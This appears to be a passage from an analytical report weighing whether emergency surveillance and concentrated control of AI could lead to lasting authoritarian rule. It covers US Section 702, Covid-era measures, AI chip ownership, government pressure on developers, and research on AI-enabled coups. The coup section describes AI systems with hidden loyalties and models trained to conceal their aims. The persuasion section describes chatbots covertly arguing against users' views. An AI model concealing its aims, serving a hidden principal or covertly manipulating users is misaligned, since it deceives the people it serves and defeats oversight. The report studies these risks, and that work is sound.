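A bigger problem is that crises may cause both the emergency and the decline. An insurgency, for example, can lead a government to declare an emergency and can also weaken democracy directly, through violence and fear. In an invented set of 1,000 country-years (each is one year in one country), 100 have a crisis and 900 are calm. Democracy has an 11% chance of eroding in a crisis year and a 4% chance in a calm one, whether or not the government declares an emergency. Governments declare emergencies in 50 of the crisis years and 45 of the calm ones. Democracy erodes in 7.7% of the emergency years and 4.4% of the rest, so the rate is 75% higher in emergency years even though the emergencies had no effect.

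The 59% figure allows for factors such as economic development and inequality, according to *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, Lührmann and Rooney's article for general readers. Those factors change slowly, though, so allowing for them may not capture the effect of a sudden crisis, which can strike even a rich, equal country. The first edition's title reflects this difficulty by comparing an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness but can also make the patient worse.

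Leaders' intentions create a similar problem, because a leader who plans to weaken democracy may declare an emergency as one method among many, and would use the others if emergency powers weren't available. The Israel Democracy Institute studied emergency powers in five formerly stable democracies that have declined. In India, Narendra Modi's government used formal emergency powers in opposition-governed states, and issued so many presidential orders that the institute calls the result undeclared rule by decree. The government also passed severe restrictions on civil liberties in the name of counterterrorism. These cases show that emergency powers are useful to leaders who want to escape checks, but not how often such powers lead to decline, because the institute chose countries where decline had already happened.

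Terrorism may also damage democracy without any emergency declaration. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* suggests three routes: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and a populist style of politics that treats opponents as enemies. It tentatively finds the last two more dangerous, but notes that the link between terrorism and democratic decline lacks robust evidence. If it is right, anyone rating Freedom in Security should pay less attention to whether the supposedly temporary law has expired and more to the agencies and political habits that remain.

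### American surveillance since 2001

The United States is a good test because it greatly expanded surveillance after a severe attack, and 25 years have since passed. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the September 2001 attacks. President George W. Bush also secretly authorised two National Security Agency (NSA) programmes that later fared very differently: one collected Americans' phone records in bulk, and the other intercepted some international communications without warrants.

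The phone records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what people said. From 2006 the NSA obtained them with secret court orders under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a provision on business records. Americans learned the extent of the programme in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked classified documents. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. In June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection that November. From then on, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval for the terms it used to search them. The NSA stopped using this narrower system in 2019 after repeatedly receiving records it had no right to, and the system's legal authority expired in 2020.

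Bulk collection lasted 14 years, a long time for an emergency measure, but it did end. Secrecy seems to have mattered more to its survival than people getting used to it, since most Americans didn't know about it for the first 12 years and Congress restricted it two years after they found out. That is worrying in a different way, because voters can't object to a programme they don't know about.

The interception programme has in effect become permanent. After newspapers revealed it in 2005, Congress gave a modified version a legal basis, which since 2008 has been Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a special court approves the general rules for up to a year at a time, and intelligence agencies can then require American communications companies to help them target foreigners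 abroad without a separate court order for each target. Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

Surveillance under Section 702 has grown. HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities* gives an estimate of 129,080 targets for 2017. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, puts the number at 349,823 for 2025, 2.7 times as many. The number of targets has risen every year since reporting began, except in 2020.

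The law's purposes have widened too. Congress added international drug trafficking to its definition of foreign intelligence in 2024. The court rejected the first application for surveillance for that purpose in February 2025 because the rules for handling Americans' information were too loose, and approved a second in April only after the government tightened them. This is clear evidence that officials find new uses for a security power, although they did it openly.

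The rules on searching for Americans, by contrast, have tightened. The agencies also collect messages that foreign targets send to people in the United States, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search the collected messages for a particular American without a warrant. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, a fall of 94%, though the 2025 figure was up from 5,518 in 2024. In 2024, Congress wrote stricter approval procedures into law and largely stopped the FBI from searching the data solely for evidence of ordinary crimes. These counts come from the government itself, and fewer searches do not mean that it holds fewer of Americans' messages. Still, the fall is inconsistent with the idea that surveillance only ever expands.

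Section 702 of FISA expired in June 2026, for the first time since its passage, after the House of Representatives voted against an extension. EPIC, a privacy group, had predicted the lapse in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) and blamed Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. According to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead ODNI for a short time. Politicians who had accepted the power became less willing to renew it when they distrusted the person who would use it.

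The surveillance itself continued and can go on until 17 March 2027, because the court approved a year of it in March and the law keeps existing approvals in force until they expire. After that, the government would generally have to get a court order for each target by showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two senior Republican senators have already asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

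In early December 2026, Congress was still arguing about renewing Section 702. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the law, expects waiting to produce "a very different 702". The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the data for Americans' communications. Even reformers mostly want to restrict the law rather than abolish it, so some version will probably return.

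Supporters explain this persistence without a ratchet, arguing that a power can last because it remains useful against real threats. The government says that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). Farm subsidies and foreign surveillance both outlived the crises that produced them, but that alone doesn't show that either was a mistake or that Congress couldn't have ended it.

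The lapse also showed that private companies can act as a check on government surveillance. According to The Washington Times (2026), Senator Mark Warner warned that phone and internet companies would stop handing over data if they lost their legal protection. The Congressional Research Service finds that the protection continues for orders already in force, and courts can punish companies that refuse. But a government that depends on private firms for surveillance has to keep them within a legal framework, and this constraint would weaken if the government controlled the firms.

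### What happened to Covid-19 measures?

The pandemic helps with the problem of common causes because almost every country faced the same crisis at about the same time. In spring 2020 V-Dem rated 48 countries at high risk of democratic backsliding from their pandemic measures and 34 at medium risk. It judged that 47 governments' responses posed little danger to democracy, which shows that a serious emergency doesn't force governments to abandon normal limits.

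These ratings were forecasts, and the outcomes varied. The most intrusive restrictions greatly expanded state control over daily life, but most ended within three years. Democracies had lifted nearly all their lockdowns and curfews by the end of 2022, and China abandoned its mass testing and forced quarantines that December after public protests.

Pandemic surveillance had a more mixed history. Singapore told residents that its contact-tracing system, TraceTogether, would be used only for tracing infections, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could get the data for criminal investigations. After an outcry, parliament limited police use to serious crimes. The government shut the system down in 2023 and deleted almost all the data. In Israel, the domestic security service tracked infected people's phones with a tool it had built for counterterrorism. In 2020 the Supreme Court required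 the government to get parliament's approval for the tracking, and in 2021 the court sharply restricted it. The government revived it for the Omicron variant, then dropped it within days.

Both governments used surveillance beyond its original purpose, and both retreated when courts or the public objected. Those checks were weaker in Hungary. In March 2020, parliament let Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. He gave up that power in June but declared a second pandemic emergency in November. In May 2022, days before that emergency was due to end, he declared another over the war in Ukraine. The government kept the power to rule by decree after the virus was no longer the justification, and renewed it for years.

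These cases are prominent rather than representative, so we can't use them to estimate what share of measures survived. They do suggest that measures are most likely to end when they inconvenience everyone and the danger has visibly faded. People living under lockdown wanted it to stop, but most people never notice that an agency is storing their messages, and surveillance becomes cheaper as technology improves. The rapid end of lockdowns is therefore weak evidence that a surveillance programme would end as quickly. In Hungary, the emergency survived because Orbán wanted it and had a large enough majority to keep it, and he had been weakening the country's institutions for a decade before the virus appeared.

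### What if the threat doesn't go away?

In Freedom in Security, the attacks get worse. Most past emergencies ended, so they are an imperfect comparison, but some democracies have lived with terrorism for decades.

Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. It let the police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers ban people from Great Britain. Parliament renewed or replaced the temporary law for a quarter of a century. It then passed a permanent one, the Terrorism Act 2000, two years after a peace agreement had ended most of the violence in Northern Ireland. Israel declared a state of emergency in 1948, and its parliament still regularly extends it.

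Britain and Israel are strong examples of emergency powers that last, and in both cases the powers came with serious abuses. Britain interned people without trial in Northern Ireland in the early 1970s, and Israel governs millions of Palestinians in the West Bank under military rule. Yet both countries kept holding competitive elections in which governments lost power, and neither became totalitarian. Britain also ended internment while the violence continued. The record therefore gives good reason to expect some surveillance powers to outlast a security crisis, especially if they are cheap, secret or useful to the agencies that hold them.

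The last step has far less support. In Germany, the clearest case, an emergency decree suspended civil liberties the day after the Reichstag fire in February 1933 and stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945. But Hitler was already chancellor and intended to destroy democracy, and the fire gave him an opportunity. In India, Indira Gandhi jailed opponents and censored the press under an emergency declared in 1975, then called an election in 1977 and lost it. Martin's story requires elected leaders who want only to protect the public to drift into totalitarian rule by expanding surveillance, and there is no clear case of this happening.

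Of the democratic declines since 1900, 1% to 3% ended in totalitarian rule, which gives a rough sense of how much less likely that outcome is than lasting surveillance. Most lasting expansions of surveillance don't lead to a substantial democratic decline. If one in ten did, and 1% to 3% of those declines ended in totalitarian rule, a lasting expansion would have a 0.1% to 0.3% chance of ending that way. The one in ten is only an illustration, and repeated mass-casualty attacks could raise the real figure well above anything in the record. But someone could consistently think that emergency surveillance is 70% likely to become permanent and less than 1% likely to be followed by totalitarian rule.

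Lasting surveillance can still make authoritarian rule worse, even if it rarely causes it. A leader who escapes the courts' control by other means, such as a coup or a captured electoral commission, would inherit databases and trained staff that earlier governments had assembled for other purposes. These would help the leader find and arrest opponents, making the regime harder to remove. A rater who considers only whether surveillance leads to dictatorship would miss this risk, which belongs partly in the severity score for every other route to authoritarian rule.

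## Is control over advanced AI becoming more centralised?

A government that wanted to use AI to read everyone's messages would depend on the companies that build the systems, much as American intelligence agencies depend on phone and internet companies. This would be easier if one obedient company built the best systems, or if the state owned those systems. Since early 2024 a few companies have increased their share of the world's AI chips, and in 2026 the American government gained a good deal of influence over developers. But capable models have also kept spreading, and several companies still compete for the lead.

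Centralisation in AI may mean any of five things: who owns the computing power, how many developers are at the frontier (close to the best performance anyone has reached), how far restricted models are ahead of public ones, how quickly downloadable models catch up, and how much control governments have over developers. These can move in different directions. Three hundred developers could all rent chips from one firm, or downloadable models could match a single dominant developer's best model every few months.

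### Who owns the chips, and who builds the models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It converts each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s based on top speed, which is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is in practice. The data also omit some owners.

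The rise is good evidence of centralisation, but it covers only seven quarters. If it continued in a straight line, the five companies would own every AI chip in the world by the first half of 2032, including those that Chinese companies and governments now own. The combined share also doesn't show how the chips are divided among the five. Each company could have about 14%, or one could have 59% and the others 3% each, and only the second split would put a single company near control.

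Cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the leading developers probably did not use most of the world's AI computing power. It also found that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding capacity faster than the world as a whole, and that the top developers could be using a much larger share within a few years. Use might then become concentrated in two or three companies even if ownership stayed divided among five.

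There is no agreed count of frontier developers. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the six companies in a White House safety accord: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. This gives a rough American count, but Nvidia mainly sells chips, and the list leaves out Chinese developers. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. By Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Whether Moonshot counts as a frontier developer therefore depends on which of these two models it has to beat on most tests. Showing that the field is narrowing would require fixing a cut-off first and then applying it to earlier years.

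### How long did the best model stay restricted?

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was unusually good at hacking. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. For a while, one private company decided who could use the strongest hacking tool available. Such exclusive access is one reason some researchers worry about AI-enabled coups.

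Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, which makes the gap for general ability about two months. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) describes it as a limited version of Mythos, and Anthropic explained in its announcement that the model's safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. The public did not get the full hacking ability that had prompted the restriction, so it would be fair to say that the gap for that ability was still open.

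### How much control has the American government gained?

The government's first clash with Anthropic was over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic's contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth determined on 3 March that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and that the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The government usually reserves this label for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

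Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (New York Post, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

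In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The September ruling still stood when Morse wrote on 20 November.

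The dispute closely fits the Copenhagen School's account of securitisation. Hegseth presented a disagreement over contract terms as a threat to national security and used an exceptional power against an American company. The courts were one of the audiences that had to accept this, and so far one court has and one hasn't. The government itself wavered after Anthropic announced Mythos, when the White House began drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

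Freedom in Security requires AI companies to cooperate with mass surveillance, or at least not to obstruct it. Having five developers is a weak check on surveillance if a government needs only one of them to agree. After its talks with Anthropic broke down, the government made deals with other leading developers, so competition made one company's refusal less of an obstacle. However, the Pentagon had asked for all lawful uses rather than for surveillance in particular, and we don't know what the other companies would refuse.

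On 2 June, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government early access to new models with advanced hacking ability. The requested period was 30 days, down from 90 in drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order explicitly states that it should not be read as a licensing requirement, according to the Washington Times (2026).

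Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed something very like a licence by using export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States (Kahn, 2026). The ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5 came out. The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 30 June the commerce secretary wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). OpenAI, meanwhile, had limited GPT-5.6 to customers the government approved, and said this process should not "become the long-term default" (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*).

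The government has kept a say in who gets the strongest models, mostly without passing a law. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI needed White House approval for the lists of partners who could use their restricted models, although the White House called participation voluntary. In August leading developers agreed to a framework for government review of their models, but Fortune (2026) found that the administration did not plan to publish it, so the public can't see which models it covers or who gets early access. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed that staff at the federal centre for AI safety, which is nominally independent within the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. An accord with six companies is also nonbinding, though Political Wire's *Trump AI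 Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes a December agreement to set deadlines, starting with hiring outside safety auditors by the end of that month.

These arrangements have centralised control. Anthropic chose Mythos's users by itself in April, but by July it needed the White House's approval. A future president could drop the arrangements as easily as this one made them. But informal control is also hard to challenge, because a company that loses out under a secret threshold may have no published rule to contest in court.

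Congress is considering more formal controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and the other two bills have no Republican backers. Licensing would give the state more legal power over developers, but it might constrain a president more than the current arrangement does if the law set clear criteria and let companies appeal.

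State ownership of AI companies is still only a proposal. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a 5% public stake in each of them the next month. A 5% stake would give the government money but not control. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for full public ownership, but it is a journalist's opinion, not a government plan. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central control. If so, these calls are weak evidence that control is coming.

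National leaders have also discussed advanced AI at summits. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. In November Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen, and the American treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards. The talks suggest that both governments see AI as a security issue, but they are weak evidence about centralisation. A deal might lead each government to supervise its companies more closely, or it might ease the race between the two countries and so weaken the case for emergency controls.

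### Models that nobody can recall

The Commerce Department's order cut off everyone's access to Fable 5, which was possible because Anthropic could switch the model off. A developer can't switch off an open-weight model, because people download it and run it on computers they choose. Tunguz (2026) lists open-weight releases and previews around July 2026 from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China and from Thinking Machines in the United States. The French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much.

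Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones as the time between an open model's release and the first date on which any closed model scored at least as high. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) applies this measure to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of ability, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 had already scored 60 by June 2026, so a lag of 3.4 months doesn't mean that open models will match the best closed model 3.4 months from now.

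Epoch AI (2026) puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of roughly four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

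Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, and holding them in memory requires at least 18 H100 chips. Most users would have to rent that much hardware, often from the companies that own most of the world's chips. A government could therefore restrict open models by regulating those companies.

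### Two trend lines from one year

In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to open models' lag on one benchmark and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. The same month, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the lag had widened slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to about four. If it kept growing at that rate, it would be nearly five months by 3 December and a year by early 2031.

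Read alone, the first analysis suggests that the leading companies were losing control of the technology, and the second suggests that they were gaining it. Both presented their data honestly but used different tests and periods. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, so the trend falls if measured up to that date and rises if measured from it. Doubleword also warned that one benchmark was not the whole picture, and repeated its analysis on 18 benchmarks. The date it projected for open models to catch up has now passed, and they are still some months behind. That doesn't prove that the lag is growing, since a one-month difference between two estimates could easily be noise.

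### What would support a forecast of concentrated control?

These measures go back a few years at most, a very short record for a forecast about 2045 or later. A lead matters for the long term if it lasts through several generations of models and its holder can keep others from catching up, so the changes in the last column are demanding.

| Measure | Latest figure | What would support the forecast |
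|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Five companies owned 71% at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | One company or government controls most of the chips, and rivals can't rent or build enough to compete |
| Frontier developers | Six companies in the American accord in December 2026 (Stan), plus Chinese rivals | The number falls to one or two and stays there, with no successful newcomers |
| Restricted and public models | About two months, from April to June 2026 (Broadband Breakfast) | The gap grows to a year or more, including for hacking and other dangerous abilities |
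| Downloadable models | Four months behind in May 2026 (Epoch AI) | The lag grows to several years, or developers stop releasing capable models |
| State control | A nonbinding accord with deadlines from December 2026 (Political Wire) | The executive can decide who builds or uses advanced AI, courts allow it, and later governments keep the power |

Any one of these changes alone would be weak evidence of centralisation. If the five companies' share of chips rose to 95% but open models stayed four months behind the best models, many organisations would still have access to nearly the best AI. Published forecasts of a government-run AI project imply that most of the rows would change at once, but such a project would not by itself amount to authoritarian rule.

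Control can also become more concentrated while the lag stays the same. A four-month lag currently equals about 8 points on Epoch AI's index, or 2 points a month. If progress became twice as fast, a developer with the same four-month lead would be 16 points ahead, and could do far more with that lead before anyone caught up.

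## Could AI make the historical record a poor guide?

A lead in AI would matter most politically if it let a ruler govern without other people's help, which no ruler has ever done. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Many of the soldiers held back, enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down, and martial law ended within hours. The base rates for democratic breakdown and recovery are all drawn from cases in which soldiers, officials and workers could hold back like this.

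If AI ended rulers' dependence on them, as Garfinkel suggests it could, that would be a structural break, a change in underlying causes that makes past frequencies a poor guide to the future. The finding that roughly 1% to 3% of democratic declines ended in totalitarian rule would then be much weaker evidence of how the next decline will end.

### Ruling without other people

The most detailed version of this argument is *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and public administration, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No such AI existed when they wrote the paper. They identify three risk factors.

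One is AI openly loyal to the head of an institution. In one of their scenarios, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they follow presidential directives, with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign in protest, and AI takes over their work. In another, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. Neither scenario requires anyone to plan a coup at the outset. Presidents have real authority over soldiers and officials, so a demand for obedient machines can sound reasonable.

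Another is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but serves someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, although this deception is basic and easy to discover. Forethought expects detection to get harder if AI takes over AI research, because fewer employees would be there to notice. It also expects detection to get harder if outside auditors have weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

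The last is exclusive access to the most powerful systems. If everyone has similar AI, rivals can keep one another in check, but a few executives or officials with far better AI than anyone else could outmanoeuvre their opponents. Several companies still compete for the lead, so this is a forecast. Forethought gives three reasons to expect fewer leading developers: rising costs, the chance that the first company to automate AI research will pull far ahead, and the possibility that governments will merge projects for security.

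More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience even an attempt. Forethought attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Replacing the soldiers with AI would remove that protection. Replacing only some of them might be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

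The argument applies in full only once AI can replace people completely. In an interview, Davidson called this point a "phase shift", since a leader whose officials use AI still needs the officials. But weaker AI can still speed up ordinary democratic erosion. Governments lack the staff to use many of their legal powers, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce the law selectively against opponents. This matters for Freedom in Security, in which governments need to watch many people but don't need a robot army.

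Forethought gives no overall probability, but it calls the risk of extreme harm significant if nobody acts and says countermeasures could make it very low. Davidson gave a number in July 2025 on the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025). According to the transcript in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson guessed that the United States has about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, and that existing political trends without AI would give perhaps 2%. Asked about the next five years, Davidson saw some risk but gave no figure.

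Both numbers are guesses. Their ratio is more informative, because Davidson attributes about four-fifths of the risk to AI. Someone who accepts the 2% but rejects the 10% disagrees with Davidson about AI rather than about American politics. The 10% can't be compared directly with Clare's 0.3% for stable totalitarianism, because a coup doesn't have to lead to totalitarian or permanent rule.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups as a greater danger than AI-enabled bioterrorism, though he said he had not compared them in depth. He reasoned that many people want more power and some of them will control AI, while very few people want to kill everyone. If that is right, a scenario in which terrorism pushes well-meaning governments into dictatorship starts from the less likely threat.

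### Rule that outlives the ruler

A successful coup could still produce a short-lived regime because, as Clare noted, a leader's death can bring change. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes three years after Stalin died, and China began dismantling Mao's economic system two years after Mao died.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought's *Carl Shulman* page dates to October 2022, Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove this problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do. Their argument has four steps:

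1. A regime could store its goals digitally, with many copies, and correct any errors by comparing them. Traditions and constitutions have no equivalent safeguard, because each generation reinterprets them.
2. AI systems that share those goals could apply them to situations the founders never imagined. The regime could keep the original systems unchanged and consult them to check whether newer ones had drifted.
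3. AI systems could do the work of governing and policing, so the regime would not need to win over each new generation of officials.
4. If no outside power could defeat the regime, little would remain to end it.

They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its goals for millions of years. This claim is only about what is technically possible, and it depends on demanding conditions. People would have to know how to give AI exactly the goals they intend. A dictator who got this wrong might lose power to the AI systems. The regime would also need to have no serious rivals, which is much harder to achieve than control of one country. Finally, someone would have to want to fix the goals permanently, and a ruler may prefer to stay free to change them.

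The argument is more relevant to severity than to plausibility. Martin's report didn't explain why the alliance's surveillance state would last indefinitely, and lock-in could be the reason. But lock-in would require AI far more capable than surveillance software, so it gives little reason to raise the severity of the scenario as Martin wrote it.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

We can test the more modest claim that AI already helps governments suppress opposition. The best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combined Chinese government purchasing records with 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020.

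They first found that local police buy more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something typically varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Simply comparing places with more and less facial recognition is therefore misleading, because places with a lot of it are often prone to protest. The technology could seem to have no effect on unrest, or even to increase it, when it was actually reducing it.

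Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. They had an algorithm select from 18 weather variables, along with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, to predict local unrest. They then checked whether the same conditions favorable to protest produced less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI. An extra standard deviation of AI reduced the effect of those conditions by about a quarter. When police had also bought surveillance cameras, the reduction was about half.

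Two checks support the result. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect of this kind, so the finding probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. Past unrest also didn't change the effect of the weather.

The result measures how strongly unrest responds to the weather, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of protests disappeared. The main estimate for AI without cameras is also only borderline statistically significant. The weather is outside anyone's control, but police chose where to buy AI, so some unmeasured difference between prefectures could still affect the result. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's political stability comes mainly from AI. Public protests still helped to end the country's Covid-19 restrictions in 2022.

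Another finding concerns whether AI replaces the people a ruler depends on. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The technology seems to have replaced some police while creating work for others, but departments still needed people. The companies that sold it also grew. Two years after winning their first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, they had produced about 49% more software, including commercial products, and they became more likely to export. Demand for repression can therefore help pay for better tools, which other governments may then buy.

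All of this evidence concerns an established autocracy. It is a reason to expect fewer autocracies to fall to popular protest, but weak evidence that facial recognition would turn a democracy into an autocracy.

### Can AI talk people into it?

Martin gave Silent Strings a low score partly because it depends on AI persuasion, whose power was speculative in 2024. Experiments have since measured it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model trying to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a message written by it, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Those figures imply that a conversation moved people about 10 points on a 100-point scale and a message about 7. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

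A changed opinion may not lead to action, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some talked to AI about a petition and others about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations lasted about seven minutes on average and raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

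Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the rise in petition signing came mainly from those who already did. An aspiring autocrat might therefore find AI more useful for getting sympathisers to act than for converting opponents. However, signing a petition takes very little effort, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in the conversation.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when users choose the subject. They gave 3,160 registered American voters a custom chatbot. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots covertly argued against their users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single, openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study shifted another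 group's opinion by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a hypothetical ballot question, the estimated effects were 1 percentage point for the covert campaign, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 21 points for the open conversation.

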